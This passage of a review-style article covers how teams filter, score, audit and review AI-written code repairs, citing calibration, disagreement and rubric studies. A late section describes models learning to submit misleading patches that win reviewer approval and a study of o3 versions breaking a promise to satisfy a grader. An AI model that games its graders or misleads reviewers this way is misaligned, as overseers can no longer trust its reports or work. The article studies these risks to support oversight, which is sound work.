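The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of 174 bugs that people had reported. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test that neither the agent nor the filters had used. Single attempts succeeded 11% of the time. Abstention alone raised this to 21%, and validation alone raised it to 29% at the top-tenth setting. The combinations did better still:

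| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate | Expected fixes, one attempt per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Abstention only | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Both, any "yes" | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Both, top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Both, top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Without a filter, a developer would look at about nine attempts for each success. The moderate combination (top quarter) cuts this to three and the strict combination cuts it to two, but both lose more than half of the fixes.

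Much of that loss comes from abstention. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in its 20 attempts. The published rates imply that abstention kept only about 17 of those, so it dropped around 30 bugs that the agent could have fixed, along with about 106 that it couldn't. Validation also rejects correct patches. Given one correct patch for a bug, it showed that patch 54% of the time if any "yes" was enough, 36% at the top-quarter setting and 16% at the top-tenth setting. Filtered success doesn't count these losses, so a team could raise it by showing developers fewer patches.

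Machine-reported bugs come with better evidence, so the researchers skipped abstention for them. One set contained 198 null pointer bugs, in which a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. Strict validation raised the success rate on these bugs from 38% to 62%, as judged by the code's owners or the researchers. The yes-or-no verdict alone made little difference.

The other set contained 50 bugs, such as memory errors, for which a test reproduced the fault. Among patches that passed this test, 50% were correct, and strict validation raised that to 62%. A developer who looked at four patches that passed the test had a 74% chance of seeing a correct one, though this helps only if the developer can recognise it. The result suggests that a model judge adds less once a good test exists.

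### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often repairs with that score are correct, so that 80% of the repairs scored at 80% are right. A score ranks well if correct repairs get higher scores than wrong ones. If 35 of 100 repairs are correct, a tool that scores every repair at 35% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. A tool that scores each correct repair at 99% and each wrong one at 98% ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

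A team that reviews the ten best patches each day only needs scores that rank patches well. Cambronero and colleagues similarly note that abstention works as long as bugs that are easier to fix get higher scores. A team that compares the chance of error with a cost threshold also needs that probability to be calibrated.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that models overestimated how often their patches succeeded. They asked three models how likely it was that a finished patch solved its task, using 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its patches succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and achieved 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and achieved 27%. Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.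 Even if every patch that failed on a broken task was actually correct, all three models would still have been overconfident.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. A standard method called Platt scaling fits a curve that converts raw scores into observed success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it cut the average gap between predicted and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1. But Platt scaling doesn't change how the patches are ranked, and the ranking was poor. Given one successful and one failed patch, the model scored the successful one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rates for the other two models were 55% and 51%. After rescaling, nearly every patch would get a score close to 35%. These scores would be accurate on average but wouldn't help a reviewer decide which patches to read.

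### Signals from the model that wrote the repair

Confidence estimates depend somewhat on the prompt. Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. In one task, a patch added a field to the data that a library catalogue fetches from its search index. With the ordinary prompt, the model gave the patch 85% confidence. With the bug-hunting prompt, it found that a later step left the field out of the response and gave 25%, and the patch did fail. Across all tasks, the share of failed patches that received at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt only lowered all estimates by a similar amount. It seemed to improve the ranking of patches for the other two models, but with 100 tasks that could be chance.

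Estimates made before the agent had written any code ranked the outcomes slightly better than estimates made afterwards, again by margins that could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. Cambronero and colleagues similarly explain why adding abstention to validation helps, even though the validator reads the same bug report. If they are right, a system should score the bug before writing a patch and keep that score.

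Token probabilities take less extra computation to obtain, because the model already produces them as it writes. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging them over a patch hides the important decisions, since most of a patch is routine code that the model is sure about. Suppose 199 tokens each have a probability of 99%, and one, the choice between "less than" and "less than or equal to", has 30%. The average is still 98.7%. In tests on 14 models and three kinds of code revision, including bug repair, the lowest token probability in the patch was the best calibrated of five scores.

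Many commercial models don't give users these probabilities, and a low value can also mean that the model was choosing between two equally good variable names. Lin and colleagues mainly compared calibration, so their result doesn't show that the lowest probability ranks patches well. Google's validation score averages over the whole response, which did worse in Lin and colleagues' tests, although Google's score covers the judge's answer and not the patch. A score based on the least certain tokens of the verdict might work better, but neither group tested that.

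A system can also generate several repairs for the same bug and check whether they agree. When Google deployed its agent live on null pointer bugs, the agent made up to five attempts per bug and chose one patch by majority vote. Voting can pick a better answer, but agreement is a poor measure of whether that answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each test. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model from the same family agreed with itself less often and was about as accurate. These were exam questions and older models, so the 48% doesn't carry over to patches, but a model can also repeat the same mistake across patches. If it misreads a bug report the same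 way in all five attempts, it will produce five matching patches that are all wrong.

### Disagreement between models

A second model may not share the first one's misreading. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software migration project in which the researchers tried another model for cost reasons. It disagreed with the original model on one piece of code, which exposed a wrong translation that the project had already accepted. The paper treats agreement as weak evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement as strong evidence that a person should check it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has the second model read the first model's answer and measures how improbable the text is under that second model, which therefore doesn't need to write an answer of its own.

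He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement to decide where experts should spend their time. Two education experts had written a codebook, a set of rules for labelling what tutors do in a lesson, with 29 labels and "none". Six models from different companies used an early version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers scored the disagreement on each remark as

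*D* = −(sum over labels of *s* × log₂ *s*) ÷ log₂ 6,

where *s* is the share of models that chose a label. *D* is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each chooses a different label. High values were a useful warning. In a separate set of 825 remarks that the experts had already labelled, the majority vote of three models was less accurate where the models disagreed more.

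GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook, using the disputed remarks to find unclear rules. The researchers tested each version by having the six models label 4,032 other remarks and comparing their labels with the experts'. Accuracy was 53.4% with the early codebook and 53.1% with the model's revision. The experts then spent just under an hour each approving, rejecting or editing the revised rules for 12 labels, which raised accuracy to only 53.7%.

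In another version of the process, the experts labelled 120 disputed remarks themselves and explained each choice, and the model revised the codebook from their answers, which raised accuracy to 64.9%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this version took just over three times as long, informed the rules for 24 labels instead of 12, and was always done last. Still, disagreement had identified cases where expert judgement was valuable, and validating the model's revisions captured almost none of that value. For those revisions, the model had to predict which side of each dispute the experts would take, and an expert who reads a tidy new rule may not notice that it settles a dispute the wrong way.

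### Size and sensitivity of the change

Small patches are easier to review, and models may be more likely to approve them. The patches that passed Google's validation at the top-quarter setting changed 18 lines on average, compared with 23 for those it rejected. This difference doesn't establish that smaller patches were more often correct. Size is also a poor guide to harm, since a one-line change to a login check can be far more dangerous than a thousand lines of formatting changes.

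Meta's RADAR system considers what a change does. According to Adams and colleagues, its model reviewer sorts the edits in each change into safe types, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a logic error or an exposed password. It approves a change without a person only if every edit is of a safe type, there are no signs of risk, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A large rewrite can be approved this way if it is mechanical.

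Meta also permanently blocks some sets of instructions for its coding agent because they target sensitive areas. A list like this indicates how much harm a mistake would do, not how likely one is. Its advantage over any confidence score is that it sends a patch to a person even when every model is confident in a wrong patch.

### Models as reviewers of plausible patches

In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for the web framework Django (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026). All had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stronger tests and a check of every label. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

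| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | $0.008 |

More effort helped every model, but Opus gained little beyond medium effort, where a review cost about $0.095. The models rejected few of the 35 correct patches. Opus rejected 2 at every effort setting, and Haiku rejected the most, 7, at medium effort.

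Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that uses a model to review code changes, and Zhang belongs to the same project. Wang declared no competing interests. The results do not make a strong case for such tools, since every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

That figure probably overstates how many real defects the reviewers missed. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks. In the six cases where the issue clearly did require it, Opus at medium effort accepted only one wrong patch. But six cases is a small sample, and Claude Opus 5.5 itself sorted the cases into these groups, and no person checked its work.

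Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their comments. A system could therefore send a patch to a person whenever the comments raise a specific concern, whatever the verdict. Shen and colleagues don't report how often reviews of correct patches raise such concerns, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

Using a different model as reviewer can help or hurt. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return the complete program, either unchanged or corrected.

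| Writer | Without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke 5 that worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. In one case it replaced a working sorted-list solution with a different data structure that failed. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, so the result may reflect the reviewer's ability more than the benefit of mixing models. Contest problems also differ from repairs in a large project. A reviewer that can only flag a patch can't break it, so for routing, flagging is safer than rewriting unless something tests the new version.

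### Confident errors that models share

Suppose two model reviewers each miss 30% of wrong patches. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of wrong patches will get past both. If they miss the same patches, 30% will, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In practice the figure is somewhere in between, and the evidence suggests that models share many of their mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors on about 1,000 items. The average for a pair of judges was 0.391. Nine judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Consensus was even more misleading when Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models for predictions before any coding. All three predicted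 the same outcome for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Choosing judges from different companies may not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which favours mixing developers. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models share more errors, so they could make fewer mistakes and still be worse at catching each other's.

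For repairs, a shared mistake often begins with the bug report. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can only check the code against itself. Google's fix specification reduced the share of wrong patches that the validator accepted in its yes-or-no verdicts from 64% to 28%. But the specification comes from the same model and bug report as the patch, so it can't supply what the report leaves out.

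In one of Google's cases, someone filed a report requesting a change in how an app displayed numbers when users chose to "burn" points. The report didn't specify that other numbers should stay as they were, though a developer would probably have understood this. The agent changed the format everywhere. The specification identified the right code but also didn't limit the change to burnt points, so the validator accepted the patch with a score in the top tenth.

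At Google, a developer would still have reviewed that patch. The filter only determines which patches developers see, and even at its strictest setting, 47% of those patches are wrong. If a team applies high-scoring patches automatically and reviews only the doubtful ones, a patch like this is deployed without anyone reading it.

### Auditing the repairs that nobody flagged

Reviewing only the flagged repairs shows how many flags were false alarms, but not how many wrong repairs the system missed. Similarly, Shen and colleagues point out that if people check labels only where a reviewer disagrees with them, every correction favours the reviewer, because nobody looks for cases where the reviewer and the label are wrong in the same way.

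Auditing a random sample of the unflagged repairs helps estimate how many bad ones the reviewer missed. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 repairs that pass the tests, and a model reviewer flags 140. People examine those and find that 90 are wrong. The other 860 go live. An engineer then picks 100 of the 860 at random, examines them closely and finds nine wrong.

- The estimated error rate among unflagged repairs is 9%, or about 77 wrong repairs out of 860.
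- The reviewer therefore flagged about 90 of 167 wrong repairs, or 54%.
- With a sample of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%, so the reviewer may have flagged as few as 39% of the wrong repairs or as many as 69%.

These numbers roughly match what Opus 5.5 at medium effort would produce if one patch in six were wrong, as among the Django patches on that benchmark. An audit that finds no errors in 100 repairs doesn't prove that the repairs are safe. The true error rate could still be about 3%, or about 26 wrong repairs among the 860.

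The auditor makes mistakes too. If the auditor catches only 70% of wrong repairs and never rejects a correct one, nine findings imply that about 13% of repairs are wrong. If the auditor also rejects 5% of correct repairs, the same nine findings imply about 6%. An audit should therefore take more time than an ordinary review, with the auditor running the program and a second person checking each rejection. The team can measure the auditor's detection rate by mixing in repairs it knows are wrong. The auditor shouldn't know which repairs those are, or what score the filter gave any repair.

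A small random sample will also contain few repairs to sensitive code. The team can audit a larger share of these repairs, as long as it picks at random within each group and weights the results by group size. It can sample discarded repairs in the same way to learn how many good ones the filter throws away.

The audit in the example finds only nine of about 77 wrong repairs, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many repairs are wrong. It can also help find other wrong repairs when the mistakes have a common cause. For example, if four of the nine come from the same misunderstanding of a library, the team can search the remaining 760 repairs for that library and send every match to a person.

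## Should the person approve, edit or write the criteria?

How a person should be involved depends on what they know that the system doesn't. Approving or rejecting is enough when a patch is clearly right or clearly wrong. If the patch is nearly right, editing it keeps the useful part. If nobody has settled what the intended behaviour is, asking about it works better. Writing criteria is worthwhile only when many patches will have to meet the same standard.

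### What each kind of involvement adds

| Involvement | What the person adds | Effort | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on a patch | Whether this patch is acceptable | Understanding the whole change | One patch |
| Edit or comment | What is wrong and what should replace it | The same, plus the correction | One patch, and others with the same mistake |
| Answer to a question about behaviour | What the program should do in one situation | Often under a minute for someone who knows the product | Every candidate for that fault |
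| Written standard | What any correct repair must do | High at the start, low for each later patch | Every patch for the fault, or for the whole project |

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. It carries less when the answer is predictable. If a reviewer accepts 90% of patches, each verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average. A reviewer may spend half an hour working out why a patch fails, but a "no" doesn't give the model that reason to use in its next attempt, whereas an edit or a comment does.

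Even a yes-or-no answer about behaviour can rule out many patches at once. Suppose a tool has 48 candidates for a bug and one is correct. A person who reads them in random order will reach the correct one after about 24 on average. If each question instead halves the remaining candidates, six answers are enough, though real questions rarely split the list so evenly.

In the online shop, the owner could answer "Should a customer with an empty cart be able to open the checkout?" without reading any code. A "no" would rule out the patch that returns a zero discount and the one that shows an error message at the checkout. The remaining patch, which makes the button inactive, would still need checking.

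### Filtering patches with questions about behaviour

*Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes InPaFer, a tool that takes a list of patches that all pass the tests and looks for differences between them. The developer then answers questions about which method should change, whether a certain line should run during the failing test, or what value a variable should have. After each answer, InPaFer removes the patches that contradict it.

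One of the bugs was in a Java mathematics library, where a loop added up the weights in a whole list instead of only part of it. The correct patch changed the limits of the loop. Two wrong patches changed a condition elsewhere, so that the failing test reached a line that set the result to zero. If the developer answers that this line should not run, that rules out both wrong patches.

Liang and colleagues first simulated a developer who always answers correctly. Across 88 bugs, with a median of seven patches each, the tool needed a median of 2.2 answers. It removed every wrong patch for 42 bugs, some for 25 and none for 21. In the cases they examined, the remaining patches behaved identically in the failing test, so no question about that test could separate them.

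They then asked 30 computer science students to fix four bugs, with half an hour per bug. For two bugs the list included a correct patch, and for the other two every patch was wrong.

| Help given | Bugs fixed when the list had a correct patch | Bugs fixed when every patch was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| List of patches | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| List and questions | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

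The questions seem to have protected students from bad patches. On one bug, all ten students succeeded without patches, five succeeded with a list of meaningless patches, and nine succeeded with the questions. In 16 of the 40 sessions with questions, students said that filtering the patches helped them understand the bug.

These results come from only four bugs, and the repair tools predate language models. The students had practised with InPaFer beforehand. A wrong answer can remove the correct patch, and the tool has little to filter when a model offers only one candidate. The method is more promising when a system generates many patches for a bug, as Google's agent did with its 20 attempts.

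A description of the intended behaviour also helps a model review code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two older models judged and corrected 492 short AI-written programs. Without a description of the task, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the wrong verdict on 44% of the programs and broke 24% of the correct ones. With a description, these figures fell to 36% and 14%.

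### Reviewing the plan before the patch

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, an agent Atlassian built that lets an engineer step in at every stage. The engineer picks a task, and the agent lists the files it expects to change. After the engineer confirms or corrects the list, the agent writes a plan for each file. The engineer can edit the plan directly or give instructions for a new one, and can do the same with the code. When the engineer is satisfied, HULA opens a pull request for colleagues to review.

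Atlassian's staff used HULA, a coding agent, on 663 tasks over about two months in 2024, including new features as well as repairs. The agent produced plans for 527 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of the plans (82%). It then wrote code for 376 tasks, but engineers turned only 95 of the results (25%) into pull requests, and their colleagues merged 56 of those.

Most of the losses therefore came after engineers had approved the plan. Some plans may have been wrong without anyone noticing, and in other cases the agent may have written bad code from a good plan. Engineers also had little reason to be strict, because they could approve a doubtful plan and abandon it after seeing the code. The figures don't separate these explanations, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted everyone who stopped as a dropout. But they show that a high approval rate for plans is poor evidence that the resulting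 code will be usable. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, perhaps because they are stricter or see different plans.

In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA to write code, only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task description. Two thirds disagreed that the code solved the whole task without human help, but 61% found it easy to understand and modify. If these engineers could only have approved or rejected HULA's work, they would have had to discard much that they could have fixed by editing.

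The plan stage also let engineers add missing information. Without human help, HULA identified exactly the right files for 84% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 15% of 369 past Atlassian tasks. Atlassian's task descriptions were about a quarter as long, and its engineers often settle details in meetings or chats. Fourteen survey respondents complained about the effort of writing more detailed descriptions.

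Another 14 had trouble going back to an earlier stage. People often notice a gap in the plan only when they see the code. A system that asks a person to approve a plan should let them reopen it later.

HULA ran on GPT-4, and current models need less help. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests. Atlassian's later, undated *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes a process in which people approve plans, while agents write the code alone and send a message when they need more context. Atlassian has apparently kept the plan review but replaced some routine confirmations with questions from the agents. The description is promotional and gives no evidence that the new arrangement catches more mistakes.

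### Keeping the sound part of a failed repair

Rejecting a patch also discards any part of it that was right. Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, measured how useful a failed repair can be. They treated a repair as two decisions: which records to change (the targets) and how to change them (the update). They planted faults in a traffic simulation and a database, so they knew the correct targets and update and could substitute either one into a model's repair.

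They scored each result by its recovery rate,

*R* = (error before the repair − error after it) ÷ (error before the repair − error after the correct repair).

A rate of 1 matches the correct repair, 0 means no improvement, and a negative rate means the repair made things worse.

In the traffic simulation, a fault changed the number of trips between certain pairs of places. The model was given only the traffic on each road and had to identify the affected pairs and choose a number by which to multiply their trips. Ye and Hu examined 54 repairs that selected too few pairs, on average 9% of the affected pairs that had any traffic. These repairs recovered 0.113 on average. Trying 28 other multipliers on the same pairs raised this to 0.437. Applying the model's own multiplier to the right pairs raised it to 0.794, which shows that the model had often chosen a good multiplier but applied it to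 the wrong pairs.

Correcting only one decision can also do harm. In the database, replacing the model's update with the correct one made 17 of 108 repairs worse. In all 17, the model had selected rows that the fault hadn't affected. In one case, it selected far too many rows and reduced their amounts by 7.7%, when the correct reduction was 25.4%. The smaller reduction did less damage to the rows that needed no repair, so a reviewer who corrected the percentage without checking the selection would have made the damage worse.

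A repair can sometimes be salvaged even when nobody knows the correct answer. Ye and Hu had a model propose two traffic repairs for the same fault, then tested both along with the two combinations that paired one repair's targets with the other's update. They chose the best of the four using half of the road sensors and scored it on the other half. The average recovery rate was 0.616, compared with 0.580 for choosing between the two originals. The extra combinations improved the result in 16 of 72 trials and made no difference in the other 56. The gain was small and varied widely between repetitions.

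No people took part in these experiments, so they show that failed repairs can contain something useful, but not that reviewers will find it. Source code doesn't divide as neatly into targets and updates, although choosing the right function and writing the wrong condition is a similar mistake. Liang and colleagues found a comparable case in code, a bug for which every patch was wrong but some contained a method the correct fix needed. Eight of ten students succeeded with the list of patches, compared with five without it.

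Whether to edit or reject a patch depends on how much effort the edit takes and how likely it is to work. In the earlier cost example, a correct repair was worth $500. If an edit takes $80 of the reviewer's time and has a 60% chance of producing a correct patch, it is worth $220 on average (0.6 × $500 − $80), assuming someone notices when it fails. The students in the 2024 experiment could edit their misleading patches freely, and most attempts still ended in a wrong fix. Editing is therefore a good choice for a reviewer who can explain what is wrong. A reviewer with only a vague suspicion would do better to run another test or ask for a new patch.

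### Writing the criteria

Reviewers may disagree about a patch because they have different ideas of what a correct repair must do. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. Three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs. Every patch had passed the test that revealed its bug. For each bug, each rater read the bug report and the developers' fix, wrote a rubric listing what a correct repair must do, and marked every patch valid or invalid.

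The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends it to three or more. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each rater accepts half of all patches, two raters will agree on 50% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.31 then means they agree on about 66% of patches, and 0.66 means about 83%.

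The three raters, each using their own rubric, had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of a bug, whether to allow unnecessary changes and what to require beyond correct behaviour. Some misread the code. The verdicts depended heavily on the rubric. When a rater judged the same patches again with a colleague's rubric, the two sets of verdicts agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). Two raters using the same rubric agreed better (0.53 to 0.84).

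The raters then discussed their disagreements and wrote a refined rubric for each bug, with the cause, requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new people judged the 52 patches with these rubrics and reached a kappa of 0.66. The improvement is large, but it comes from only five bugs, and the raters already knew which patches had caused disputes when they wrote the rubrics. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, since everyone who uses a flawed rubric can make the same mistake.

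#### Editing a model's draft

Writing a rubric from scratch takes time, so Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft one for each of 50 bugs. One researcher edited each draft and another checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The typical change was equivalent to 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite.

Most of the edits were deletions. The researchers removed or relaxed unnecessary demands in 31 rubrics, such as a requirement to add tests. In ten, they loosened requirements that would have accepted only the developers' own solution, and in nine they corrected factual errors. They added something to only three. The drafts may have been nearly complete, or the researchers may have overlooked what was missing, as people can when they edit a finished text.

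The model then used the edited rubrics to judge 115 patches for 48 of the bugs. Three researchers judged each patch with the same rubrics and discussed any disagreements. The model's kappa with the human verdict was 0.57 on all 115 patches and 0.75 on the 81 where the researchers had agreed before any discussion.

The published rates make it possible to work out how many patches the model accepted with each kind of guidance:

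| What the model judge received | Correct patches accepted (of 44) | Wrong patches accepted (of 71) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 41 | 22 | 0.57 |
| Unedited draft | 29 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Developers' fix without a rubric | 37 | 29 | 0.39 |

Human editing cut false rejections from 15 to 3, but the judge also accepted three more wrong patches than before. This fits the edits people made, since deleting excessive demands lets correct patches pass but gives the judge no new reason to reject wrong ones.

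With the edited rubrics, the judge caught 69% of wrong patches and rejected 7% of correct ones. That is close to the better reviewer in the earlier cost example, and it costs a model call. But the comparison favours the edited rubrics, because the people who set the correct verdicts also used those rubrics. All the raters in this part of the study were also its authors, and none had written the original code. A test with independent maintainers could give a lower figure.

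Of the 22 wrong patches the judge accepted, 14 were ones the human raters had initially disagreed about. In 15 of the 34 disputed cases, the raters disagreed because someone had overlooked a requirement in the rubric.

Editing a model's rules helped far more here than in the tutoring study by He and colleagues, probably because a rule that requires unnecessary tests is easy to spot.

#### When a rubric is worth writing

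A rubric for a single bug saves time only if it replaces enough reviews. If editing and checking the rubric takes 40 minutes and carefully reviewing one patch takes ten, the rubric saves time from the fifth patch onwards. That is useful to a company testing its repair tool, because it may generate 20 patches for the same bug and repeat the test with every new version. A live bug usually gets only a few patches. Google's draft rubrics were also based on the developers' fix, which doesn't exist yet for a live bug. Shi and colleagues haven't measured how much time their method saves.

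Most teams would benefit more from rules that apply to every bug. Shi and colleagues propose one that would reject any patch with unnecessary changes. Disagreement over such changes accounted for 9 of the 34 cases where people disagreed and 9 of the judge's 25 mistakes. A team could settle the question with a one-sentence rule, though a strict version would also reject some patches that work.

### How much involvement do developers want?

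Developers may not want to answer questions or edit rubrics. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 103 software practitioners. When asked how they would like to work with a repair tool, 71 described little interaction, such as supplying the initial information and waiting for a result, and only three wanted a lot of interaction. Most would review up to five patches for a bug, but only 22% would review as many as ten.

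The same people were fairly willing to contribute when asked about specific tasks. About 69% said they could supply more tests, and 58% would tell the tool whether particular outputs were correct, usually for no more than ten examples. InPaFer's median of 2.2 answers is well within that limit. The respondents seem to have objected more to a long dialogue than to giving information.

More recent surveys suggest this is still true. *Hedwig*, a 2026 paper on supervising coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review.

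Developers now share more of the early work with agents. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) studied the 2025 writings of four prominent developers and then surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026. The four developers had done the planning themselves and decided what information to give the agent. The survey's 171 agent users thought the person and the agent should share both tasks about equally. Nearly everyone still held developers accountable for an agent's mistakes.

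These surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and none had a representative sample, so they can't be used to measure a trend. In 2021, interacting with a repair tool mostly meant supplying tests or logical conditions. Developers can now discuss a plan in ordinary language, which may be why people who would still dislike constant interruptions accept joint planning. A few well-timed questions would probably suit most of them.

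Developers who helped design a review tool also wanted to choose where to look closely. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with the toolmaker JetBrains and 17 practitioners. The participants considered trust the most dangerous problem, because a model presents risky and routine code with the same confidence. In the resulting design, a reviewer moves from an overview of the change to individual files and then to short passages, with risk marked at each level. Acceptance is provisional, so a reviewer can approve part of a change and send the rest back.

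In a follow-up survey, 63% of 43 practitioners expected the design to reduce their effort, but they had seen only an animated demonstration, and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops. Nobody measured whether the design helps people find faults. The design also depends on reliable risk markings, which current models are poor at producing. The most frequent complaints in the workshops were about broken code and code that didn't match the developer's intent. Heander and colleagues left these problems to the stage where the model writes the code. Asking developers what they intend at that stage could prevent some mismatches that a review screen cannot fix.

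### Learning from reviewers' decisions

Each approval, edit or comment could also improve later repairs. Shi and colleagues plan to have their judge send uncertain cases to people and use the answers to revise the rubrics. A developer could also train the repair model itself on reviewers' decisions. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues for including human preferences in training, citing their role in making language models good at conversation. Edits should be especially useful, because each one gives the model a rejected repair and a better one for the same bug.

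The model may learn to win approval, which is easier than writing correct patches when reviewers miss faults. Suppose a model can correctly fix half the bugs it is given and reviewers approve 90% of correct patches. If it reports failure on the other half, reviewers approve patches for 45% of all bugs. If it submits misleading patches for that half and reviewers approve two thirds of them, roughly the students' rate, the total rises to about 78%. Training on approvals alone would therefore reward the misleading patches.

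Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a related tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The versions came from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to follow their intentions behaves exactly like one that aims to satisfy the grader. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of the same model on invented documents that gave the grader opposite preferences.

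In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely as training continued to follow the coding style the grader supposedly preferred rather than the style users preferred.

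The documents described an automated grader, and nobody has run the same test on a model trained with human verdicts on patches. The problem could still arise with human reviewers, since they are also graders when they decide a model's reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour may only teach such a model what a particular grader checks. A model trained on review comments might learn which faults reviewers notice.

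A team can reduce this risk by training on stronger evidence than a quick approval, such as a patch's record after deployment or the result of a thorough audit. It should also keep some audits out of the training data. If the model learns from every check, the team has no independent way to tell whether the model's patches are getting better or only more convincing.

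## What changes when the repair is to data or a test set?

A repair to data or to a test question is usually harder to check than a repair to code. Often there is no program to run, nobody may know the true value, and a wrong correction looks like a right one. Suppose an import error in the online shop replaced one digit of a customer's phone number with an x. A model with no other information has to guess the digit, and it will be wrong nine times out of ten. The new number has the right length and passes every format check, so staff can no longer see that it is faulty, as they could when it contained an x.

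Rules about the data catch some mistakes, but a record can satisfy every rule and still be false, so rule-based quality scores like the one in Guided Data Repair can overstate how well a repair tool works. Similarly, if an editor replaces one wrong answer in an answer key with another, the benchmark runs as before and keeps marking correct answers wrong.

### Experts repair an exam

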